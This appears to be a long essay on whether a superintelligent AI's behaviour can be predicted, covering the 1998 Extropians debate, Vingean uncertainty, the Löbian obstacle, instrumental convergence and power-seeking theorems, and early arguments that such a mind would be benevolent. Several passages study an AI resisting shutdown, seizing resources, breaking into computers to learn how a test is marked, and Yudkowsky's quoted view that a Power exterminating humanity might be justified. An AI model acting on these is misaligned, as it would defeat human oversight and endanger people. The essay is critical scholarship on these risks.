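Hanson denied that humans would be like goldfish. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer who had worked on the encryption software PGP, accepted for the sake of argument the harsher comparison that posthumans, the superhuman successors of people, are to us as we are to insects. Insects seem to understand nothing about humans, but Finney denied that it follows, as Vinge concluded, that we can understand nothing about posthumans.

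Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, at least as humans use the word, so he suggested basing the comparison on something they can do, which is model the world. A butterfly finds flowers, rests when it needs to and avoids predators. It may do all this as mechanically as a robot, but its instincts still embody a fairly detailed model of the world, including humans. Finney thought this model works as well for humans as it does for other things. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive around humans without predicting anything about human culture. By analogy, people could draw simple conclusions about how posthumans will behave, even if the mental life behind that behaviour is far beyond human imagination.

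The argument refutes the claim that a huge gap between minds rules out all knowledge of the greater one, but it is less reassuring about survival. Insects got their model of people through natural selection, which took a very long time and killed enormous numbers of them. Humans meeting a Power for the first time would have no such history. An insect's model also omits most of what people can do to it. It may help a mosquito dodge a hand, but not anticipate a town's plan to drain the marsh.

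### "It is the Will of God"

Sandberg had likened talk of an unknowable future to an appeal to the will of God. He objected more to the effect of the word "unknowable" on people than to the reasoning behind it. He thought the idea ended discussions and encouraged people to treat the Singularity as destiny and feel helpless before it. On his *Transhuman Page*, he introduced the subject with a joke definition from a transhumanist glossary, which describes the Singularity as a black hole in the Extropian worldview, with gravity so strong that nobody can shed any light on the far side.

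Hanson quoted Sandberg's complaint and added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people who tried to analyse the world after the Singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge gave them no support, though he didn't quite rebuke them. He replied that he liked to speculate about what superhumans might be like, partly because it was fun. If the takeoff was soft, he wrote, such speculation was "a matter of life and death". Presumably he meant that people would then have time to act on their conclusions.

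None of this shows that superhuman minds are knowable. The claim that they are unknowable may be discouraging and still be true, and anyone who believes it is entitled to say so. But a person who tells others to stop looking should have a strong argument that there is nothing to find, and analogies with goldfish are not strong enough. On 20 September, near the end of the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the Extropians list, Mitchell Porter wrote, apparently as a joke, that he had listed the possible outcomes of the Singularity and flipped a coin, and had thereby confirmed that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible to human beings.

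### What Vinge conceded

Vinge's replies to his commentators contain two versions of the claim. The milder version, which he still considered very credible, is that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also still supported the stronger version, that superhumans would be unknowable, but only as an intuition. Hanson had argued that a creature with human cognition could understand higher minds in a general way, though perhaps slowly, and Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against this. He offered some considerations against it, but admitted, with an apology, that several of them depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially on analogies with distributed computer systems.

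The milder claim survived because nobody had much reason to dispute it. Hanson granted that higher technologies might make possible "styles of cognition" radically different from ours. Sullivan could have accepted the claim, since he agreed that minds a thousand times faster might arise and swamp us. But the claim is only a comparison with the past. Quantum mechanics is harder to understand than the steam engine, but physicists still understand a great deal of it.

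Vinge wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" of superhumanity, like Hanson's, increasingly plausible. He credited the change to two big influences, and other remarks he made that month suggest where they may have come from. In his reply to More, he recalled an interview that More and his wife Natasha had done with him the year before. On 16 September he told the list that two developments had impressed him since his 1993 essay. One was the progress of fine-grained distributed systems, in which many small processors share the work. The other was the "Metaman" scenario from Gregory Stock's book of that name, in which people and their machines gradually merge into something like a single global organism. Someone in the audience at a 1982 conference had told Vinge that this version of the Singularity had already happened centuries ago.

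Vinge came to suggest that a superhuman mind might extend the arrangement of a human one. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, including much of what people call creativity, and the self-aware part is probably very small. A superhuman might likewise coordinate vast amounts of information below the level of awareness, through an internal society of simpler agents, an idea Vinge took from Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Above them there might be a part that makes decisions based on their output, and it might not be much deeper than a person. The creature would seem a lot like a human with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'".

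Sullivan thought that such creatures already existed. In a post of 13 September, he observed that no one person is said to fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies make both. A company's consciousness isn't superhuman, because its chief executive is only a person. But the executive's decisions draw on a superhuman amount of earlier work by other people, and their consequences are too complex for anyone to grasp. Direct links between brains might make this process more efficient without fundamentally changing it. Sullivan added that a science fiction writer might find the result impossible to write about, even while an economist saw only a modest increase in national output.

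If Vinge and Sullivan were right, humans could talk to the self-aware top level of Vinge's superhuman more or less as equals, but they might learn less than they hoped. People recognise a face at once but can't explain how, because they can't observe the process. The top level would have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. It could honestly report that a plan felt right without knowing why. To find the reasons, humans would have to study the lower levels, where the amount of computation would again be the obstacle.

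Vinge didn't settle on this more approachable superhuman. When asked to bet, he called betting foolish but ranked a very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution first, and the gentler Metaman tied for third. Michael Lorrey had argued on the list that the Singularity was only a horizon, because the limit of people's foresight retreats as they become more intelligent, so nobody ever reaches it. In a post of 19 September, Vinge agreed only that this would be true for a person who became greater than human, the same exception he had made for his friend in robotics. For everyone else, he expected a change as great as the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". Neither animal has general language, so the comparison assumes the second threshold that Hanson had asked him to show.

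## What can be predicted about a mind smarter than its observer?

Hanson and Vinge disagreed about whether people could understand a greater mind, but people often predict things they don't understand. A beginner playing a chess master can't follow the master's plans or guess most of the moves, but still knows he will lose.

### Moves and results

Yudkowsky built on this example in two posts published on consecutive days in October 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, he wrote that he can't predict where a better player will move but can predict that the player will win, and that each surprising move makes him more confident of this. If he could predict every move, he could play those moves himself and would be just as good as his opponent.

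Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site where Yudkowsky explained many of his ideas, applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers had to give up foreseeing its moves to build a program that played better than they did, but they always knew that it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty is this inability to predict the moves while knowing the goal, and the tax lawyer's client is in the same position.

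In the second post, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what it means for him to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays chess too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore affects only how he expects the game to end, not which moves he expects.

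Chess players have a formula for this sort of confidence. In the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player whose rating is D points above his opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players have D = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

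Suppose, generously, that the weaker player can guess half of his opponent's moves. His chance of guessing all forty moves of a game is one in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. But if his opponent is rated 800 points higher, he can predict that he will lose and almost always be right. He doesn't need to know how his opponent thinks, because the ratings come entirely from the results of past games.

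A Power would have no past games to rate, and no rule book defines what it would count as winning. Even in chess, the rating formula works only if both players want to win. A grandmaster rated 2,000 points above her six-year-old son may lose to him on purpose.

Yudkowsky used an example to explain what such a forecast requires. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. To do so, he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. Someone who believes in superintelligence already grants that a Power has the ability and the knowledge, but people would still have to find out what it wants.

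### A random player with the same moves

One reader of the first post objected that a player who moves at random is just as hard to predict, and that the result of his game is just as easy to predict, since he will lose. The objection is correct, so unpredictable moves are not in themselves a sign of intelligence. Arbital's entry uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to separate the two cases. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down how probable he thinks each legal move is. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random with those probabilities.

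The observer assigns the same probabilities to either program's next move, but he expects Deep Blue to beat him and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he should worry, because the program has probably found something good that he missed. He can relax if RandomBlue makes an unlikely move, because its random draw has probably produced a bad one. A list of move probabilities leaves out what the observer knows about Deep Blue's aim, and he can't calculate far enough ahead to recover it from the list.

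Readers of the second post were less impressed. One pointed out that a pinball takes an unpredictable path and still ends up in the hole at the bottom, although gravity isn't intelligent. Another compared Kasparov to a thermostat. Nobody can say when a thermostat set to 20°C will switch the heating on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict that the room will stay at about 20°C. This reader thought there was nothing strange about Yudkowsky's examples, because every control system behaves this way.

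The thermostat is a good comparison, and it makes Vingean uncertainty seem much less strange. For any system that keeps correcting its course towards a target, the end state is easier to predict than the path. However, a person can read a thermostat's setting, so the comparison doesn't help with a machine whose goal is hidden or defined in unfamiliar terms.

The method also has an exception in very simple, closed games, where the observer may already know the best play and even a superintelligence can't surprise him. At noughts and crosses, for example, it could do no better than draw against a careful child. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an intermediate case, in which a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. A Power would act in the world, where people know much less about which moves are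 possible.

### Trusting a successor

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, tried to make this kind of confidence precise by asking how a machine could trust an improved version of itself. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) wanted an agent to reason reliably about its future versions even if those versions are far more intelligent. Like Deep Blue's programmers, the agent can't work out its successor's actions in advance, so it has to approve the design in some more general way.

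Standard decision theory hides this problem. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explained in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that the theory assumes logical omniscience, so an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows exactly what that self will do. A real agent can know that its future self will act rationally without knowing what it will do.

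One approach is to use proof. Suppose that an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and that it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, so it needs to prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. If both reason in the same formal system, the agent has to prove inside that system that the system's own proofs are trustworthy.

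A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes it hard for an agent to justify trusting a successor that reasons in the same formal system. Löb showed that if a system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P itself. An agent that accepted the sentence for every P could therefore prove every P, including the statement that a disastrous action is safe. The agent can avoid this by building a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor would have to build a weaker one still. Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

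An agent that trusts its future self without proof has a different problem. Suppose it must press a button at some point, on any day it likes. Each day it decides it can wait, because it trusts tomorrow's self to get the job done. Tomorrow's self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. They add that the positive results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop at a good enough result.

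More recent work tries to get around this obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that most standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and philosophers also use, become inconsistent when the agents they describe can reason about themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid this problem. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a self-modifying program should accept only changes that come with a proof, so that people can still prove things about the whole system.

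These methods may be useful to engineers, but they are little help in predicting a Power's effect on the world. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent can prove a theorem of arithmetic without observing anything, but a proof that its action will have good results depends on assumptions about how likely various observations are and whether its memory is reliable. Such a proof is no more certain than a statistical estimate from the same assumptions. This also makes the Löbian obstacle somewhat less serious, since people rely on surgeons and airline pilots without proof that their trust is justified, and a good estimate has been enough for them.

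### An impossibility proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turned the chess observation into a formal proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

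The step from predicting a mind's decisions to being as smart as that mind is doubtful. A poor chess player can predict a chess program's moves perfectly by running a copy of it, but he is still a poor player without the computer. Yampolskiy could reply that the player and the copy together form a smart system, but then the proof applies only to people without such help.

Even if every step is sound, the proof rules out very little, because it concerns only exact predictions of every decision. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and he notes that Deep Blue's developers correctly predicted that it would try to win. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the paper under a later, suitably narrow title, which refers to the impossibility of "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

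An observer may be unable to predict every action even of a mind no smarter than itself. The survey also cites the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who proved in 2001 that in some games perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other from their past play, although neither is smarter. Similarly, two good rock-paper-scissors players can't guess each other's next throw, but each can predict that he will win about half of the rounds that aren't tied.

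Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a computer science result stating that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will show some particular non-trivial behaviour. The theorem still allows proofs about individual programs, and programmers do prove such things, especially about programs written to make the proof easy. Yampolskiy himself reports work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computer models whose detailed behaviour nobody can predict except by running them. They found that a much simpler calculation could predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these models.

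He concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI" impossible. This doesn't follow, because one can sometimes rule out a result without predicting any of the steps. A bishop that starts on a light square will never reach a dark square, however good the player is. Guaranteeing that a Power was safe would require a similar fact about the Power and the world it acts in. Nobody has found one, which is a better reason than the proof to doubt that safety can be guaranteed.

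### What the laws of physics exclude

In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Nielsen looked for restrictions in the rules of the physical world similar to the chess rule that keeps a bishop on its colour. He first pointed out that an event can be predictable without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to give Clinton a very high probability. For Nielsen, a future is unpredictable only if people have to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, and he thought it "ridiculous" to claim that about a world with superhuman AI.

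Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Nielsen took this, and the lack of any evidence for such signals, as a strong reason to believe that even a dominant AI couldn't send them. If he was right, a Power that arose on Earth today would need more than four years to affect the nearest star.

People can also discover new limits without any new physics. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proofs used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, but nobody had noticed the consequence for more than fifty years. Nielsen thought there might be many more such results. He therefore objected to the idea that forecasters should give up because anything the laws of physics allow will become possible. Even if that is true, somebody still has to work out what the laws allow.

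Other limits come from mathematics. Some problems are solvable in principle but take so many steps that no machine could finish. If the best method for a problem needs 2<sup>n</sup> steps for an input of n bits, an input of only 300 bits needs about 10<sup>90</sup> steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen's example was "Succinct Circuit Value", the problem of finding the output of a huge circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently in all cases. Nielsen wrote that the proof covers quantum computers too, but it is still only a very plausible conjecture that they face the same limit.

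Arguments of this kind assume that people have the relevant laws right. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's contributors on both sides. On one side, chemists understand reactions well enough to be confident that an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. On the other, people in the tenth century couldn't have foreseen what people in the twentieth could do to them, although both had the same kind of brain, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know the true laws. It is reasonable to be most confident about what the laws rule out where the evidence for them is widest. Relativity has passed many precise tests, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a clever speaker can persuade people to do.

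The exclusions also rule out too little to be of much comfort. Knowing that a Power can't travel faster than light doesn't tell a person whether it would destroy her town. Nielsen admitted that the exclusions are "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions.

### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom was bolder in the same symposium. He thought people could predict with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, which he doubted, he thought economics would help predict some of their behaviour.

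The first forecast conflicts with Vinge's explanation of Fermi's paradox, as Bostrom noted. A wave travelling at half the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about 200,000 years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years. If many civilisations had produced superintelligences that behaved as Bostrom expected, one of their waves would probably have reached Earth long ago. So either such civilisations are very rare or the forecast is wrong, and astronomers can't yet tell which.

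Bostrom then proposed a way to predict much more, which he called the track hypothesis. People will create the first superintelligences, or perhaps become them, so people can influence what these minds value. A superintelligence with advanced technology will be able to make the world fit its values. To forecast the distant future, one should therefore find out what the most influential people are likely to value when they create the first superintelligence. Each plausible value defines a "track". Once the world is on a track, it moves steadily towards a final state that contains as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence values.

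This hypothesis turns a question about an alien mind into one about human beings, whom we know better. It also gives people a reason to steer towards one future over another, whereas a sceptic who thinks such a mind can't be predicted has no such reason. But the hypothesis assumes that the creators' values pass into the machine intact and then stay fixed. Bostrom expected them to stay fixed because he thought a superintelligence wouldn't change its most fundamental values. The hypothesis also assumes that one set of values dominates. If several groups build superintelligences that then bargain with each other, the result may be a compromise that doesn't maximise any particular goal.

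The first assumption is the weakest. Bostrom recognised that the creators might accidentally give the machine the wrong values, but he thought this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made". He found it plausible that a superintelligence could want to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, but hard to see why anyone would build one that did. If such mistakes are rare, there are few enough tracks for forecasters to study. But if they are common, there are about as many tracks as ways to make a mistake, and knowing the creators' values helps little.

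Some values also don't call for maximizing anything. A superintelligence that wanted only to keep a promise, or to protect one valley from flooding, might stop when it had done enough. The track hypothesis works best for minds that always want more of something.

### Forecasts without a known goal

Unlike the rest of the track hypothesis, the forecast of a colonisation wave doesn't depend on which track the world is on. A superintelligence that wants pleasure and one that wants park benches both have a use for more matter. This is an early example of instrumental convergence.

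Arbital's entry gives the example of a giant alien machine. People who found one might have no idea what it was for. If they saw superconducting cables, they could still guess that it moved electrical power from one place to another, because that is useful for so many purposes. An observer can be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals, whereas in the example of the car to the airport, the destination is easier to predict than the route.

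The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI would try to improve itself, protect its goals from change, protect itself from harm and acquire resources, unless its designers specifically counteracted these drives. His example was a robot built to play chess. If the robot's only goal is to win games, it has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't win while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, whoever owns it.

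Bostrom gave a more careful version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some means would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed preserving itself, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology, and acquiring resources. By then he treated reasoning from these shared means as one of three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives. The others were to rely on the skill of its designers, much as in the track hypothesis, and to expect it to inherit human motives if people made it by copying a human brain.

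Bostrom also warned that convergence doesn't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, since it might find ways to get what it needs that would never occur to us. If the argument is right, we can predict that a Power would want energy, but not whether it would buy a power station or take Mercury apart to build solar collectors. Yampolskiy went much further. At the end of his paper proving that superintelligence is unpredictable, he asserted that instrumental goals are universal and all reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. Nothing in his proof supports this very confident prediction.

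Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the claim into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used a standard mathematical model of decision-making, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They defined an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over all the goals it might have.

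Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one final state, and the right path leads to a junction from which it can reach any of three others. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so each of the four final states is equally likely to be the one it likes best. An agent that plans perfectly will go right in three cases out of four, because three of the four states lie that way. If the state on the left stands for being switched off and there are a hundred states on the right, the agent would accept being switched off in only one case out of 101.

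The theorem generalises this example to any model with the right kind of symmetry, where one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus something more. For most goals, it is then optimal to keep the larger set of options. The original theorem assumes that the agent acts perfectly, sees the whole state of its world and, for the main results about final states, cares enough about the distant future. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the first two assumptions and showed that a similar tendency appears in imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing their goals can easily redirect them from one outcome to another.

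"Most goals" means most of the goals produced by assigning the same rewards to the states in different orders. Engineers don't choose goals this way. They train a system towards a particular goal, which may be one of the few that favour being switched off on request. The numbers also depend on how the model's builder divides the world into states. If she counts being switched off on a Monday and on a Tuesday as different states, the left path leads to more states, so more goals favour it.

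In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed, for the sake of argument, a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires, and used decision theory to see which choices it would be more likely to make. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to prefer choices that gave it more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation or acquiring resources.

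If an agent's desires could be about anything, then for every desire it could satisfy by taking a pile of gold, there is another it could satisfy by leaving it. The agent is therefore no more likely to take the gold than to leave it, unless the gold would open up further choices. Gallow concluded that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

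Gallow and Turner agree more than their titles suggest, since both find a tendency to keep options open. They differ mainly on how much this implies about real resources and people. Random desires are a poor guide to that, because nobody plans to give them to a machine. People are likely to build machines that make money, do research or win wars, and more resources are nearly always useful for these goals. Convergence is therefore a fairly good forecast for a mind with a large, open-ended goal, but a weak one if people know nothing about the mind's goal.

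### Systematic and erratic mistakes

All these forecasts assume that the mind pursues some goal consistently. Neither Vinge's critics nor Omohundro had machines to test that assumption on. Researchers can now at least check whether existing AI models, when they fail, make the same mistake each time or a different one.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, answered this by dividing a model's error into two parts, bias and variance:

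error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define a model's "error-incoherence" as the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. Bathroom scales that always read three kilograms too high have an error-incoherence of 0, because all their error is bias. Scales that read three kilograms too high half the time and three too low the other half have an error-incoherence of 1, because all their error is variance. Both have the same mean squared error, but only the owner of the first scales can correct for it.

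The researchers asked each model every question at least 30 times. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This is partly because models reason longer on harder questions. But when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were still clearly more erratic, although about equally accurate.

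On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of the smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more erratic, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

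Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of advanced AI may sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that an AI consistently pursuing a wrong goal is less likely. If so, Vingean uncertainty would be a poor guide to these failures, because an observer can't use a system's goal to predict the outcome when the system isn't consistently pursuing that goal.

There are several reasons not to extend this result to a Power. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and total error falls as models improve. Suppose that one model has an error of 10, half of it from variance, and its successor has an error of 4, three quarters of it from variance. The successor's mistakes are more erratic, but its variance has fallen from 5 to 3, so its overall behaviour is easier to predict. Engineers can also reduce variance. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's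 answers, its variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as expected from theory. They note that averaging is often impractical for an agent in the real world, which can't undo its actions and try again.

The tasks also had clear targets, and the researchers believed that training had not aimed the models at seriously wrong ones. They worry that if training does aim at the wrong target, the resulting systematic error would come to dominate as models improve, because other errors would shrink towards zero. Omohundro and Bostrom were concerned with this same case, a very capable agent with a goal its makers didn't intend, and the experiment barely tested it.

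Even when an agent pursues one aim consistently, people may recognise the aim too late. Suppose an AI taking a test breaks into another company's computers, and investigators later conclude from its records that it wanted to learn how the test was marked. That aim explains the break-in and is easy to understand, since students want to know the same thing. But someone who had not known it beforehand could not have predicted the AI's interest in the marking or the break-in, and even someone who had known it might not have predicted the break-in.

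## Why did some writers expect a Power to be benevolent?

To predict what a superintelligence will bring about, people need some idea of what it wants. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky thought a Power would want whatever is truly good, regardless of who built it or what they told it to do, because it would be clever enough to find out what that is. Other writers hoped a Power would be kind for different reasons, mostly analogies with existing things such as bacteria, companies and children.

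### A mind clever enough to be good

In his contribution to the 1998 symposium, Yudkowsky asked whether the Singularity is a good thing and answered "Yes". His argument has four premises:

1. Moral questions have true answers, which don't depend on what anyone believes or wants.
2. The more intelligent a mind is, the more likely it is to find those answers.
3. A mind that finds out what is good will try to bring it about.
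4. A Power would be far more intelligent than any human, and far more able to carry out its decisions.

If all four are true, a Power will do what is right, and will do it more reliably than any human.

Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't deduce the ultimate good himself, so he aimed to help create minds that could. He also thought that if someone had a sound argument that a Power's plans were wrong, the Power would think of it too and change its plans.

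Yudkowsky (2000) appealed to history to connect intelligence with moral knowledge. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he argued that virtually everyone in the past, including his younger self, would have been wrong about the deepest questions of how to choose, because they lacked arguments that people found later. He expected at least as many fundamental arguments to remain undiscovered as he had already found, and a greater mind would be better placed to find them.

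This is a reasonable inference if moral questions have answers. Anyone who thinks slavery was always wrong must think that whole societies can be slow to learn a moral truth. But it is harder to see why a mind that knows what is good would care about it, since a person can know which foods are healthy and still eat something else.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing rational goals, which have reasons behind them, from arbitrary goals, which somebody simply put there. If a mind that keeps redesigning itself loses a rational goal, it can work the goal out again from those reasons, but an arbitrary goal lost even once won't come back, because nothing else in the mind supports it. He gave an 85% chance that beyond some level of intelligence rational goals are certain to win, at least in AIs that humans could design. As a precedent, he pointed to clever humans who had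 replaced the goals evolution gave them with their own.

Suppose a hospital loses its rule book. The surgeons will soon reinvent the rule about washing their hands, because they know about infection, but nobody will reinvent a rule about wearing green. They can do this only because they still want their patients to live. A mind can likewise recover a lost goal if it served some further goal, but a final goal serves nothing further. Yudkowsky therefore needed the truth about what is good to give any mind that understood it a reason to act, whatever else that mind wanted. He assumed this more than he argued for it, and philosophers still dispute whether any moral truth could work that way.

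### An AI that starts without a goal

Yudkowsky also tried to work out how to build such a mind. In *SITE*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long design document, to the Extropians list. One of his joke titles for it was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". In his design, the programmers would give the AI no final goal. It would start from a blank slate and reason its way to a goal from the possibility that something is worth doing. He called this an interim goal because the AI would hold it only until it discovered what really matters.

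In a post of 24 February 1999, Yudkowsky set out the steps. Either at least one goal has some value, or every goal has a value of zero. If every goal has a value of zero, it makes no difference what the AI does, so the AI can ignore that possibility when it makes a choice. Let p be the probability that something has value, and let D be how much better action A is than action B if something does. The expected advantage of A over B is then

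p × D + (1 − p) × 0 = pD

Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 1% chance that anything matters, but that if anything does, action A is ten units better than action B. The expected advantage of A is then 0.1 units. The AI chooses A because nothing counts in favor of B, and it would make the same choice at any probability above zero.

An AI with no goals doesn't yet know which goal has value. But it can infer that thinking about the goal will help to achieve it, whatever the goal turns out to be, and that greater intelligence will probably help too. It would therefore end up trying to become more intelligent and find out what is good.

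Yudkowsky regarded this as the safest and most elegant design. In his symposium contribution, he warned that an AI ordered to serve humans might come to read "humans" as robots, or "serve" as exterminate, and would still obey the order. He expected that if an AI whose goals rested only on logic began to reason badly, its goals would collapse and it would become inert. This is too hopeful, because bad reasoning often produces a definite wrong answer. Such an AI might reach a false idea of the good through a single mistake and pursue it energetically.

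Two days after the February post, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined a contest between his own AI design and one by Bostrom, which Yudkowsky gave the fixed goal of maximising joy. Both AIs have precautions such as "Don't harm humans", and at first they make the same choices. Then each redesigns the part of itself that handles goals. Yudkowsky's AI has reasons for its goals and precautions spread throughout its knowledge, so it can translate them into the new system. If it omits this step, it shuts down. Bostrom's AI has only an instruction with no reasons attached, so it may discard the instruction as a leftover from a bad design and keep running, with unpredictable results.

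He had realised only that day that an AI would probably replace its goal system early on. He admitted he had been "flat wrong" about this, but thought his older design would have survived the mistake. The example is a fair argument for explaining a goal to a machine instead of merely installing it. It is much weaker evidence that the machine would be kind, because the precaution against harming humans came from the programmers and not from the AI's own search for the good.

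### Objections on the mailing list

Under Yudkowsky's "Prime Directive", programmers must never let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into an AI. In September 1998 Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance which goals another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that it would be suicidal to conclude that programmers may put in whatever coercions they like. That is true, but it doesn't answer Broderick's question. The problem is serious for anyone hoping to survive, because a Power might find concern for human beings arbitrary.

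Bostrom suggested giving a superintelligence respect for human rights from the start, as a hedge. If there is an objective morality, he wrote, a superintelligence with an unfettered intellect should discover it and change its values accordingly, whatever values it started with, so Yudkowsky should have no objection. The hedge would then do no harm, and it may save everyone's life if moral truths don't exist or can't change a machine's values. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as a rational outcome of their debate, but he worried that a conflict between the starting values and the interim goals might drive the AI insane. In September 2000 he wrote that he had changed his position and now thought programmers could give an AI default goals, in case there turned out to be no "meaning of life".

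The most damaging objection came from another subscriber, Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He pointed out that the interim-goal argument considers only two possibilities, that some goals have value for everybody or that no goals have any value. It leaves out the possibility that a goal has value for one agent and none for another. If the AI took Fabulich apart for spare parts, it could be right to count this as a gain and he could be right to count it as a loss. Unlike universal meaninglessness, this possibility doesn't cancel out of the calculation, because if it is true, Fabulich has a good reason not to help build the AI.

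Yudkowsky replied within hours that he had since separated interim goals from objective morality. The AI needed to assume only that one option in each choice was "most correct", he said, and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This keeps the design workable but removes the reason for expecting benevolence, because an AI that does what is most correct for itself, rather than for everyone, may not treat people well. In another post, Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might come to believe in objective morality, subjective morality or whatever its programmers told it, depending on how it reasons and what it knows. The programmers would then have to choose its reasoning and knowledge very carefully, and in doing so they would be designing its values.

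### Good, but not necessarily for people

Even if every premise of Yudkowsky's argument is true, a Power might still kill everyone. Its conclusion is that a Power would do what is right, which may not include keeping humans alive. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in his symposium contribution, warning readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity, and that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". He wrote that if a Power exterminated people, its reasons would be so compelling that the victims would agree if they became Powers themselves.

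He had earlier said that the Powers would be ethical. In *Singularity Analysis*, he wrote that he hadn't realised at the time that he had no idea what "ethical" meant, or that the ultimate good could involve using all of humanity for its atoms. The most likely candidate he could find for something with objective value was the experience of pleasure, and a universe with the most pleasure might well contain no human beings.

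He reduced the fate of humankind to three questions: whether Powers need atoms for anything, whether they value humans, and whether they would upgrade humans by force.

| Do they need atoms? | Do they value humans? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | They die. |
| Yes | Yes | They become Powers or stay human, whichever is more efficient. |
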